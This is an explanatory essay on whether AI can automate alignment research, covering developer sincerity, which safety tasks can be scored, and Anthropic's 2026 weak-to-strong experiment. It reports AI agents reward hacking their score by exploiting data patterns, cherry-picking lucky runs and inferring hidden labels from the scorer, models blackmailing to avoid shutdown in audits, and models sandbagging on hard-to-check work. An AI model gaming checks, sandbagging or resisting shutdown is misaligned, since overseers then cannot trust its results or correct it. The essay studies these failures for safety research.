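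Like outsiders, people who work at AI developers want reassurance. One critic points out that anyone who believes ordinary machine learning research will solve alignment can take an enjoyable, well-paid and prestigious job at an AI developer without feeling guilty. A hopeful plan probably helps developers recruit.

So developers do gain from the promise, but that has no bearing on whether the plan would work.

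### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up little by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that a sincere speaker would be much more willing to take than an insincere one, usually because it uses up money, time or an advantage over rivals.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere about automating alignment research. The table uses invented percentages to show how much each of three observations should change that estimate. Each figure in the last column is the sincere developer's percentage divided by the sum of the two percentages beside it.

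| What the outsider sees | How often a sincere developer would do this | How often an insincere one would | Chance that the developer is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It announces the goal | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| It makes an expensive promise and keeps it | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| It makes an expensive promise and does not keep it | 40% | 90% | 31% |

An outsider can learn almost nothing about a developer's sincerity from the announcement, because nearly any developer would make it. A broken promise is much stronger evidence, but it does not prove that the developer was pretending. Sincere organisations also break promises when money runs short, leaders change or a plan's supporters lose internal arguments. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the compute people expected is evidence of this kind against the company. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment is weaker evidence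 of pretence, because the company was open about it.

OpenAI's 2022 plan carried very little risk for the company. But the 2023 pledge specified an amount of compute, which journalists and senators could ask about, and OpenAI received bad publicity over it. A developer that expected to ignore its promise would have done better to leave the amount out.

The 2026 experiments were more than talk, but they didn't require a great sacrifice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from an Anthropic fellowship programme, an agent tested an idea by training a model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip. Anthropic might also have paid for this work just to please its customers. The results are much better evidence that agents can do some alignment research than that Anthropic would give up anything important for that research.

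Delaying a profitable release would be a more convincing signal, as would publishing results that alarm customers and regulators. Automated alignment research could produce such results. One defender who replied to Lermen wants to use it for frightening demonstrations that strengthen the case for a pause. A developer that paid for and published those demonstrations would worry people instead of reassuring them.

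### Whether the plans are too vague to criticise

Lermen thinks that leaving alignment to AI at some unspecified point in the future sounds like what someone with no plan would say. He thinks supporters have not published anything specific enough to criticise properly. One reader thought several of Lermen's objections missed the best version of the plan, but agreed with him about the lack of specifics and was dismayed by the proposals for what research the AIs should do.

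Still, the general idea is evidently clear enough to criticize, since Lermen's essay makes several specific objections to it. He argues that AI systems could give people false accounts of how a model works, because a false explanation can score well on the current measures of explanation quality. He also argues that people could discover that a model is plotting something and still not know how to build one that isn't.

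OpenAI's 2022 plan was clear enough for Yudkowsky and Soares to reject its method, which they described as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. But they strongly supported the decision to publish the plan, according to a response written up by Rob Bensinger, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued that a written plan makes an organisation state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and notice when new information undermines an assumption. It also lets organisations compete to have the most sensible plan. They accepted that a company might have to leave some details vague, for example to avoid revealing ways to make AI more capable.

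They then challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans of their own. Yudkowsky's impression at the time was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. So two people who expected OpenAI's method to fail still preferred a company that had explained what it meant to do. Publishing a plan may improve a company's image, but it also helps the company's critics. A company that wanted only the image could have published something that made fewer assumptions.

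The complaint about vagueness is much stronger when it concerns what would count as failure. Another critic observes that each year passes without AI transforming alignment research, and supporters can always say it will happen next year. The critic asks what result would persuade them that the approach was not working, and whether it would come early enough for governments to act. Developers have not answered these questions, though they have been specific about single experiments. The August study, for example, named ten faults, measured them with public tests, and compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers. But the most detailed accounts of how the whole process might go, or go wrong, come from Bowkis and colleagues at a government institute and from Carlsmith before he worked for a developer.

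### Whether relying on AI is an admission of defeat

A more hostile version of the argument holds that a developer who plans to have AI solve alignment has admitted that it cannot solve the problem itself. On this view, the developer faces a problem of unknown difficulty, believes that humanity's survival depends on solving it, and plans to use a method that nobody has ever used. The critic who makes this argument compares the developer to a space agency that wants to land on the moon before anyone has invented metalworking. The agency has only wooden rockets and no idea what material could survive burning rocket fuel, but it reports good progress because it used maple in 2020 and now uses oak.

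Much of this is true, and OpenAI conceded some of it in 2022. But researchers normally start without a solution, and they often use new tools to look for one. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the common jibe that developers want AI to do their "alignment homework". He questions whether anyone assigned it as homework, since people generally don't object to using AI for coding or cancer research. People also expect AI to help build more capable AI, so it would be strange to insist that humans do all the alignment research themselves.

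Carlsmith's reply answers the suggestion that developers are shirking, but it works less well against the wooden rocket analogy, where the space agency is absurd because it plans to launch. A cancer laboratory that relies on AI and gets nowhere has no drug to sell, whereas a developer that relies on AI for alignment and gets nowhere may still have a more capable model ready to train. The critic's best objection is to developers continuing to build before the method has worked. A developer could use AI for alignment research and still hold back its next model until the research succeeded.

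The same critic would think better of developers if each safety plan opened with a disclaimer that the plan is frighteningly risky, that the company would much prefer everyone to slow down, and that it is going ahead only because the world has not agreed to do so. The critic argues that omitting this disclaimer makes a slowdown less likely. Outsiders assume that the companies have the problem under control, so they do not press for an agreement, and the more cautious developers then feel forced to carry on.

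Developers came closer to this kind of candour in 2026, in an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and in Anthropic's defence of its new policy. Neither company calls its own plan bad, so the critic would not be satisfied. But if OpenAI's main aim were to reassure people, Pachocki would probably not have published something so pessimistic.

### Selective cynicism

Critics can also be suspected of believing what suits them. In one online exchange, a critic argued that developers only pretend to work on alignment, because their business depends on treating the most serious threats as unreal. A defender replied that Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, then the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had all signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Employees who wanted to discuss the danger could cite their bosses' signatures. The critic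 gave no weight to Altman's signature, and expected that any employee whose worries got in the way of the company's goals would soon lose influence.

The critic then argued that the prospect of guilt-free jobs gives many people a reason to want ordinary machine learning to solve alignment. Most people who expect it to do so, the critic therefore concluded, probably came to believe this because it was convenient.

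The defender called this selective cynicism. Mainstream machine learning is difficult and very competitive, and a theorist who decides that it cannot solve alignment gets to do pleasant research at a non-profit instead. The defender had heard people use that argument to dismiss theorists and found it no more convincing than the one about company researchers.

The defender is right that motives cannot settle the question, since both sides have them. But a developer with a convenient false belief may train a dangerous system, while a theorist with one may waste some donors' money. The developer also stands to make far more money from the belief. These differences are a good reason to ask developers for more evidence than theorists, but not to assume that developers are pretending.

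In the exchange, the defender and the critic worked out why they disagreed. The defender expects successful alignment research to look much like normal machine learning, as training on human ratings did, and so thinks developers are obviously trying. To someone who thinks the answer has to come from theory, the same work looks like public relations. The critic agreed with this diagnosis and admitted to knowing more about how companies behave than about the technology. Some accusations of bad faith are therefore technical disagreements, which evidence about a company's motives can't resolve.

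### Sincere researchers and a reassuring message

Researchers at a company may be fully sincere about a plan that executives value mainly for how it sounds. OpenAI's record fits this reading quite well. Leike probably would not have complained about compute when he resigned if he had seen the project as mere publicity.

Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, when he published his essay on automating alignment research in 2025. He gave a talk on the subject at Anthropic that April and left to join the company in November. According to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works there on Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The essay was therefore not a company statement, but readers have some reason to be more cautious about anything he now writes in favour of the plan.

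In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith accepts that a salary and shares could distort his views, and that safety researchers who join a developer may lead the public to trust it more than it deserves. He arranged to write about AI in general without Anthropic's approval, though he needs its approval to write about his own work there. He also believes he is substantially more worried about misalignment than is typical of Anthropic's leaders and staff. If so, a company can gain credibility from researchers whose concern its leaders only partly share.

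In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists two dangers that critics would recognise. The first, which he calls "cover", is that developers could use the idea to excuse dangerous work on capabilities. He agrees that this could happen, but argues that people should judge the idea on its merits and look for other ways to limit its misuse. The second, "complacency", is that people may expect AI to take over the problem and forget how much work humans still have to do first. He largely agrees with the critics about this danger, and asks for detailed accounts of what a responsible handover would look like.

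A defender can also reassure people by accident. One critic read MacAskill's review and concluded that he thought alignment was going very well and the leading developers were sensible. MacAskill replied that he finds the current situation crazy and thinks the option of slowing down would be extremely valuable. Another researcher thought the critic had misread the review, so this is weak evidence about readers in general. But if a specialist can get that impression, a legislator with less time might too.

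The idea that researchers are sincere and executives are calculating has a serious drawback: it can explain almost anything. Anyone who holds it can credit the researchers when the research is good and blame the executives when the money runs out. The idea would look wrong if executives repeatedly gave up something valuable, such as an early release, because the alignment research was not ready. It may also draw too sharp a line between the two groups. An executive can believe in a plan and also like how it sounds, and people tend not to look hard for flaws in a belief that suits them.

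Developers have paid for real experiments, and some of their senior staff have publicly described the problem as unsolved, so the claim that they are only pretending is weak. The stronger criticism concerns what developers ask people to conclude. Automating alignment research is a reasonable goal, but it is not yet a reason to believe that training more capable models is safe, and a developer that tells worried people that it is claims more than its research can support. Lermen's own position is close to this. In reply to a defender, he wrote that AI can help with narrower problems, such as understanding what happens inside a model, and that he had aimed his criticism mostly at the frontier developers promoting the plan, not at independent organisations.

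## Which alignment tasks can be scored and which cannot

An AI agent can improve quickly at a task when a computer can score each attempt. Developers can train the agent on the score, or try different instructions and tools and keep the ones that raise it. They have no such score for some questions, such as whether a safety method will still work on a model that nobody has built yet. How far AI can take over alignment research therefore depends on how much of the work can be scored, and on whether the rest matters more.

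### Work that already has a score

Several branches of alignment research have usable measures, as Leike explains in *Alignment is not solved*. Researchers who train a strong model with only a weak teacher report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that their method closes. Control researchers use automated attacks to test precautions meant to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. Anthropic uses automated auditing for the models it releases. One AI system puts the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown or a job as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another grades the transcript.

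Leike calls the audit score very imperfect but the best measure Anthropic has, and it has guided improvements. Most of the models that worried Leike in early 2025 would blackmail people to prevent their shutdown. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour. The measured rate fell to about zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, and was still about zero in January 2026.

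frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, lists more tasks with a result that anyone can check. They include auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and another has to find it, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Because checking is so easy, people can give such work even to an AI system that they do not trust. At least two small companies now specialise in building safety research tasks. Researchers have also made benchmarks for a few kinds of work, such as auditing, but frmsaul wants a single large one, so that developers would race to build the best safety researcher.

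Alignment work that cannot be scored can still involve concrete experiments. Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers can experiment on AI models more freely than biologists can on animals or neuroscientists on brains. Alignment researchers can look inside a model, alter it and repeat the experiment at computer speed, often with less computing power than capability research needs. They could lose this computing advantage if they had to repeat the expensive first stage of training many times, for example to find out whether it produces scheming models.

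### Three ways of dividing the work

In November 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task has a solution that is easy to check, as in a programming contest, where a program either passes the tests or fails them. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described fuzzy tasks as somewhat ambiguous and said they might have no single correct answer. Even when a true answer exists, people usually cannot find it and rely on substitutes, such as a reviewer's opinion.

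Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower group, hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Summarising is fuzzy because no formula defines clarity, but it isn't especially hard to supervise, since most people can tell a clear summary from a muddled one. Systematic flaws matter because asking more reviewers helps when their mistakes are random, but not when they all err in the same direction.

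Carlsmith instead divides research by how people can judge it:

- In number-go-up work, people mainly ask whether a precise measure improved, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tasks.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here, because people have reliable ways of checking proofs.
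- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question by the time people need an answer, so they have to think and argue. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are typical examples.

These categories do not depend on how much imagination the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He thinks people have generally judged normal science well but conceptual research poorly, with experts disagreeing about the latter for a very long time.

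Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work by purpose into empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (deciding what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct alignment work. Direct alignment work is engineering to make a particular AI system better aligned, for instance by carefully reviewing its training data.

Experimenters normally design their own measures. Cotton-Barratt accepts that this is often the hardest part of their work, but still counts it as conceptual work because agents could plausibly automate the rest of experimental research without being able to do it.

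The three classifications overlap a lot. Number-go-up tasks and proofs that a computer can check are crisp. Much of normal science is fuzzy, because whether an experiment was worth running can't be scored, but people judge it fairly well. Conceptual research is fuzzy and people judge it badly, so it most closely matches hard-to-supervise tasks. Empirical research in Cotton-Barratt's sense includes most number-go-up work and most normal science, except for the design of measures. Direct work can be crisp or fuzzy.

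### Where eight tasks fall

The table sorts eight real tasks by these definitions. Several of the placements are debatable.

| Task | Crisp or fuzzy | How people can judge it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a model's resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks | Crisp | Number-go-up | Empirical when comparing methods, direct when fixing a product |
| Finding a flaw that another team planted in a model | Crisp | Number-go-up | Empirical |
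| Explaining which internal steps led a model to a false answer | Fuzzy | Normal science | Empirical |
| Checking a model's training tasks for ways to cheat | Partly crisp | Number-go-up or normal science | Direct |
| Designing an honesty test | Fuzzy | Mostly normal science | Conceptual |
| Choosing between research proposals | Fuzzy | Normal science or conceptual, depending on the proposals | Empirical or conceptual |
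| Judging whether a method will hold for stronger models | Fuzzy | Conceptual, until such models exist | Conceptual |
| Writing an overall safety assessment | Fuzzy | Conceptual | Conceptual |

The clearest disagreement is about the honesty test. Experiments can help researchers design it. For example, a researcher might train one copy of a model to lie and check whether the test catches it. In an online discussion of his essay, Carlsmith argued that scientists often have to judge which of two measurements better captures something, but have plenty of experimental evidence to help them. By that standard, designing the test is mostly normal science. But researchers can't determine by experiment whether a true but misleading answer should count as a lie, and that decision is conceptual by either definition.

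If Carlsmith is right, agents that can run good experiments could also improve many of their own measures. Cotton-Barratt's view implies instead that agents may soon run enormous numbers of experiments using measures that people still have to design.

A small change to a task can also change whether it can be scored. Resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks can be scored, but real attackers invent new ones, and frmsaul lists some kinds of resistance to attack among the problems that are harder to score. An auditing game is easy to score because somebody knows what the flaw is. With a newly trained model, nobody knows what flaws there are, so if a search finds nothing, either the model is sound or the search was poor. Anthropic gives detecting deception as an example of safety research that is hard to verify, because researchers have to work out what a model believes and intends. It also lists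 judging research proposals as hard to verify, and notes that a poor choice of direction can waste a lot of time.

Even writing the code for an experiment, which Bowkis and colleagues treat as crisp, involves some judgement. One reader of Leike's essay pointed out that an agent writing code decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns to mention. The reader concluded that people cannot separate the fuzzy parts of research and check only those. Leike replied that most of these small choices do not matter much, but agreed that poor performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weaknesses.

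Some questions also can't be scored because finding the answer would be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that this may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. An engineer can test an idea for making a model better at mathematics by training the model, but a researcher can't safely test an idea for stopping a very capable model from seizing power, because the test would require giving the model an opportunity to do so.

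### Whether the scorable work is the decisive work

Critics of the plan often accept that AI can do the scorable research, but doubt that safety depends on it. Lermen compares alignment to an excavation where nobody knows what lies under the surface. If the site is all sand, enough workers with shovels will finish the job, and AI can supply the workers. Lermen thinks sand over bedrock is more likely. The sand represents many small problems, including parts of the effort to understand models' internal workings, while the bedrock represents problems that only a breakthrough of genius could solve, however much human-level AI labour is available. His examples of these harder problems include the theory of agency and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down).

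Lermen presents this as a guess, and the history of the field gives some support to both sides. Carlsmith notes that researchers could once discuss deceptive models and scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided) only in theory, but can now test some of these ideas because models have become more capable. Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal that AI systems debate each other before a human judge began as conceptual research, and researchers have since run experiments on it. But such ideas became testable only after models became stronger, which is little help to a developer who needs to know whether a stronger model will be safe before building it.

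Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI can do the decisive part. Chapter 11 of their 2025 book has the title "An Alchemy, Not a Science", and according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 11*, it covers whether people can simply direct AI to solve the problem. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review that shortens the book's title to its initials, sets out the two versions of the plan that they reject:

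- In weak superalignment, AI only helps people to understand what is going on inside models. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a fairly unintelligent AI could do this. But they compare it to learning what goes on inside atoms, which is not a plan for building a nuclear reactor that won't melt down.
- In strong superalignment, AI does all the alignment work. They believe that a merely human-level AI could not do it, and would tell people so if it were honest. An AI more brilliant than humanity's geniuses might be able to, but people could not trust such a system until they had solved alignment. They would also be very unlikely to tell its correct solutions from incorrect ones, or its honest solutions from traps.

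Most defenders of automation want something between these two versions. One replied that the plan requires agents that people can trust with a year's worth of ordinary machine learning research, not genius. The defender said thousands of these agents could work together, and bootstrapping would extend the approach to stronger systems. A critic answered that Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks. The critic also doubted that fixing one fault helps fix the next, since an overseer that no longer makes up facts is not much better at dealing with flattery.

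The reviewer rejects the comparison with alchemy and sees AI safety as more like raising an army that will not stage a coup. People understand why soldiers sometimes disobey, and they have tests that give moderately promising results, but they can't easily check how well the training will hold up in unfamiliar circumstances. The reviewer is about 75 per cent confident that the ideas needed to reach moderately superhuman AI safely already exist. One reader objected that this assumes its conclusion, because anyone who could reliably make soldiers do what people really want would already have solved alignment in general. Even if the reviewer is right, the remaining task of judging whether good behaviour will last in new conditions is one of the hardest to score.

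### Whether people would recognise a solution

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that the main obstacle is the people who would use the AI. He compares them to a client in a comic video who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and does not understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who ask AI to solve alignment would not know what to ask for, might misunderstand a truthful answer, and could not tell a real expert from a confident bluffer. Worst of all, they would not notice when the work had gone wrong, so they could not improve it by trial and error.

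In one of his examples, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly finds that it is only predicting what text would normally follow such a question. Their boss concludes that the model is not trying to deceive them, and so trusts the answer. But the answer is not evidence about the plan. The example is dated, since developers now train models to answer questions and not merely to continue text. People could still make the same mistake of treating a finding that a model isn't deceiving them as proof that its plan is safe.

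*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* sums up this worry, which Yudkowsky shares, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The worry is that if people train an AI to do research they cannot do themselves, it will reproduce their bad ideas.

One reader objected that Wentworth's argument proves too much, because people successfully pay others to do intellectual work all the time. This works because checking work is often easier than doing it. In the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claimed that this is true of academic research, including alignment research. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that if alignment research were not easier to check than to do, even a person who had fully solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. But the reviewer also worried that an AI that learned to explain itself well on familiar problems might not do so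 on alignment, and that a reckless company might ask its AI for a plan and act on bad advice.

Both sides can point to real cases. A customer who knows nothing about wiring can see whether the lights come on, but not whether the cables will overheat in ten years. Some alignment tasks can be scored because people can check the results as easily as the customer checks the lights. Wentworth's argument is about tasks where the work can have flaws that, like the bad cables, the people judging it can't see.

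A contributor to the online forum LessWrong similarly argued in 2024 that AI can do alignment research for people only if they could already do it without AI. People can automate work that they know how to describe, or ask for proposals and choose the good ones. Proposed prime factors of a number are easy to check because anyone can multiply them together, but a new design for a city is much harder to judge. The contributor added that if safety requires something other than today's machine learning, a company would have to change direction or stop. Whether it did so would depend on how seriously its people took warning signs, just as it would without AI.

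The contributor conceded that AI could make the work much faster, which could decide the outcome if people need 30 years to solve alignment but have only five. The contributor also treats people's ability to judge solutions as fixed, while Wentworth thinks they can improve it. His main advice is that people should learn more about aligning systems smarter than themselves, since even a partly informed client gets better results than an ignorant one.

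### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith replies to the critics that automated experiments could help people judge work that cannot be scored. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot more conceptual research, and says this is where he worries most about failures of evaluation. But he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP, at the level of top human experts, needs no major conceptual advance of the kind that experiments cannot check. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which does not necessarily require its builders to do much physics.

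So Carlsmith would automate empirical research first, because people can check it, and use it to develop ways of checking the rest. He suggests several experiments:

- Two AI systems debate a question to which the experimenters know the answer, one arguing for the truth and the other for a falsehood. The experimenters see whether a judge who starts out ignorant reaches the right answer.
- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce those results with the model's help.
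- Researchers put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and find people who cannot spot them. They then test whether AI assistance helps these people to do so.
- A model forecasts events that took place after its training data end, so that researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened.

Agents could also study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about how far to trust it on level 3. Other agents could examine the model's internals for signs that it is not really trying to give correct answers.

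This is a good answer to the claim that AI can help only where people could already judge a solution, because it offers them a way to become better judges. It also partly answers Wentworth, since a client who cannot assess an expert's work may still be able to test a method of supervising experts on cases with known answers. But most of the experiments depend on somebody knowing the answer, and a method that helps people find a planted mistake may not help them find one that the whole field makes. Carlsmith accepts that the experiments are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where people agree less about what is true or even good. He also accepts that the physics test would not work on a scheming model, which could behave well at every level that people can check.

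Early results on fuzzy tasks have been discouraging. Anthropic's alignment team focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025, and Leike reported that it had not made much progress. The team's best guess was that thinking longer does not help models on the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable answers, so its methods had little to improve. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described models as barely trying on work that is very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks. That description is an impression, not the result of a controlled experiment. A year earlier, Carlsmith had found models to be useful partners for philosophy and better at it than most smart undergraduates.

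Leike suggests some ways around the problem. Developers could train models on examples of good research taste, or let agents try many ideas and keep only the interesting findings, which other agents would replicate. In some areas, they could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents try to raise their marks, and rewrite the scheme whenever the agents found a way to cheat. These methods would probably get more useful work out of agents, but people would still have to supply the standard, as examples, a filter or a marking scheme.

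Cotton-Barratt warns that the standard could do harm if it is wrong. If developers become better at aligning models than at measuring alignment, pushing models towards the best available score could leave them less aligned than if developers had followed their own judgement. Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry the automation of experiments, because agents need much the same skills for capability research and developers are building those anyway. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is more urgent to work out which scores the agents should try to improve.

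## The weak-to-strong supervision experiment of April 2026

In the first of Anthropic's two 2026 experiments, Wen and colleagues chose a problem that already had a score to improve. They asked a team of AI agents to find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 1 means it does as well as it would after learning from correct answers. Two researchers had reached 0.23 in a week, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The one method that Anthropic tried on a production model made no measurable difference.

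### The problem and the score

The problem comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper by OpenAI's former Superalignment team. The team pointed out that training on people's ratings works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, and that nobody could reliably rate a million lines of complicated code. Superhuman systems did not exist yet, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

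The larger model, the student, may learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But its initial training may already have taught it to recognise good answers, in which case the teacher's labels only need to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues found evidence of both. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically closed about half of the gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Encouraging the student to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent on language tasks. The results were much worse when the models had to judge which chat response was better, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

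These fractions are the performance gap recovered (PGR), and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives its formula, which in words is:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (fully supervised − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on the same test. Suppose, using invented figures, that the weak teacher picks the better of two chat responses 60 per cent of the time, and that the strong model does so 80 per cent of the time after training on correct labels. The gap is 20 percentage points. A method with a PGR of 0.23 closes 4.6 points of the gap and brings the student to 64.6 per cent, while a method with a PGR of 0.97 brings it to 79.4 per cent. PGR is negative if the student ends up less accurate than its teacher. PGR also depends on the size of the gap, so one percentage point of accuracy changes it by 0.05 here, but would change it by 0.2 if the gap were only five points.

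### How the agents worked

Wen and colleagues used two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion. The teacher did better than chance on the chosen tasks but much worse than the student was capable of. One training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test ideas quickly.

The experiment used three datasets, each with a two-way choice: which of two chat responses is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. Each dataset had one test on material similar to the training data and another on different material. The second maths test drew on AIME, an American school competition, and the second code test used harder problems.

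The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own sealed computing environment, tools for training models, and the code for the methods the two researchers had already tuned. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could test ideas as often as they liked by sending predictions to a remote scorer, which returned a PGR.

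The agents chose how to organise their research. In trial runs, a fixed sequence of steps had made them perform worse, because they rushed untested ideas into full-scale training. When left alone, they tended to test the main assumption on a small scale first. But each agent did get a deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying tools for looking inside models or changing how much each training example counted.

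The two researchers, both on the team, had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One method trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. A third draws out the student's own judgement without a teacher, and the last trains the student to write criticisms that help the teacher judge. The best method scored 0.23 on the chat data.

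### The agents' results

The agents' best method reached 0.97 on the same data. They worked for a total of 800 hours (about 89 hours each), and the computing and model use cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour.

The starting directions helped a lot. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without them, and Anthropic reports that this team reached almost three times the human score, well short of the directed team's 0.97. The undirected agents soon settled on similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in each family. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different one. It fell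 quickly in the undirected team and stayed higher in the directed team.

This result bears on whether agents need research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Wen and colleagues suggest that diversity may substitute for taste, since agents can run many cheap experiments and keep what works. They may be right, but much of the diversity in this experiment came from outside the agents. When the researchers asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas were heavily skewed towards a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work. The comparison also involved only one team of each kind, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

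The researchers had worried that the agents would keep adding tricks until a method fitted only one dataset. The methods did become more complicated at first. Later, scores kept rising while the code's length and complexity hardly changed, partly because the agents often removed components one at a time to see which mattered.

### One method step by step

One of the agents' methods, which Wen and colleagues call EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It combines the teacher's labels with the student's own opinion, giving the teacher less weight on examples where it is probably unreliable:

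1. Before any training, the method asks the student which of two responses is better. It words the question in several ways and presents the responses in both orders, then records how strongly the student leans each time.
2. For each example, it notes how confident the teacher is, which way the student leans on average, how much that varies with the wording, and whether teacher and student agree.
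3. It uses these clues to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind. The correct labels are unavailable, so it picks the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most likely.
4. It combines the student's lean with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
5. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities, after softening the uncertain ones. It then repeats the estimate with the trained student's predictions and trains again, for two rounds in all.

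As a hypothetical example of the fourth step, suppose the student gives response A a 70 per cent chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right only 60 per cent of the time on examples like this, the chance that A is better falls to about 61 per cent. If the teacher is right 90 per cent of the time, it falls to about 21 per cent, and the student learns to prefer B.

A statistician would recognise all of these steps, but other methods were stranger. One kept only the half of the examples whose teacher labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label. It scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues could still follow all the methods, and found that checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. They expect methods to become harder to follow and check if developers reward agents only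 for results.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents' progress had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure:

- Agents exploited patterns in the data. The most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose it.
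- On the coding task, agents ran the code against tests that they had written themselves and read off whether it worked.
- Agents repeated the same training with different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
- Agents used the scorer's responses to work out some of the hidden labels.

Running the code to find out whether it works defeats the purpose of this experiment, though it is normally a sensible check. The weaker model stands in for people and the stronger one for a superhuman system, and the difficulty is that people may have no such test for that system's work.

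The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of research. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same tricks came back. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on hacks. The team also used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to game than the maths and coding data.

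Disqualification works less well against lucky results, because choosing whatever scores best is also how the agents were supposed to make progress. If a method's average PGR is 0.50 and chance typically moves a single run's result by 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.63 on average, even though the method is no better. The agents never saw the test answers, but they could use the test to choose between versions of a method. Researchers normally use a separate validation set for that and save the test for the end. Wen and colleagues concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set.

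Burns and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem in 2023. They too checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. In the 2026 experiment, the maths and coding data were held out in the same way, so the results on them are better evidence than the 0.97.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that agents had found on the chat data and applied them to maths and code. They allowed themselves to adjust settings, but not to add or remove parts. Anthropic's summary gives the scores:

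| Method | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Their second-best method | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The best method still scored twice as high on code as the best human-tuned method. Luck in the original search could not easily produce these results. The second method failed because it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code than on maths. A developer would want to know about such a dependency before using the method on something important.

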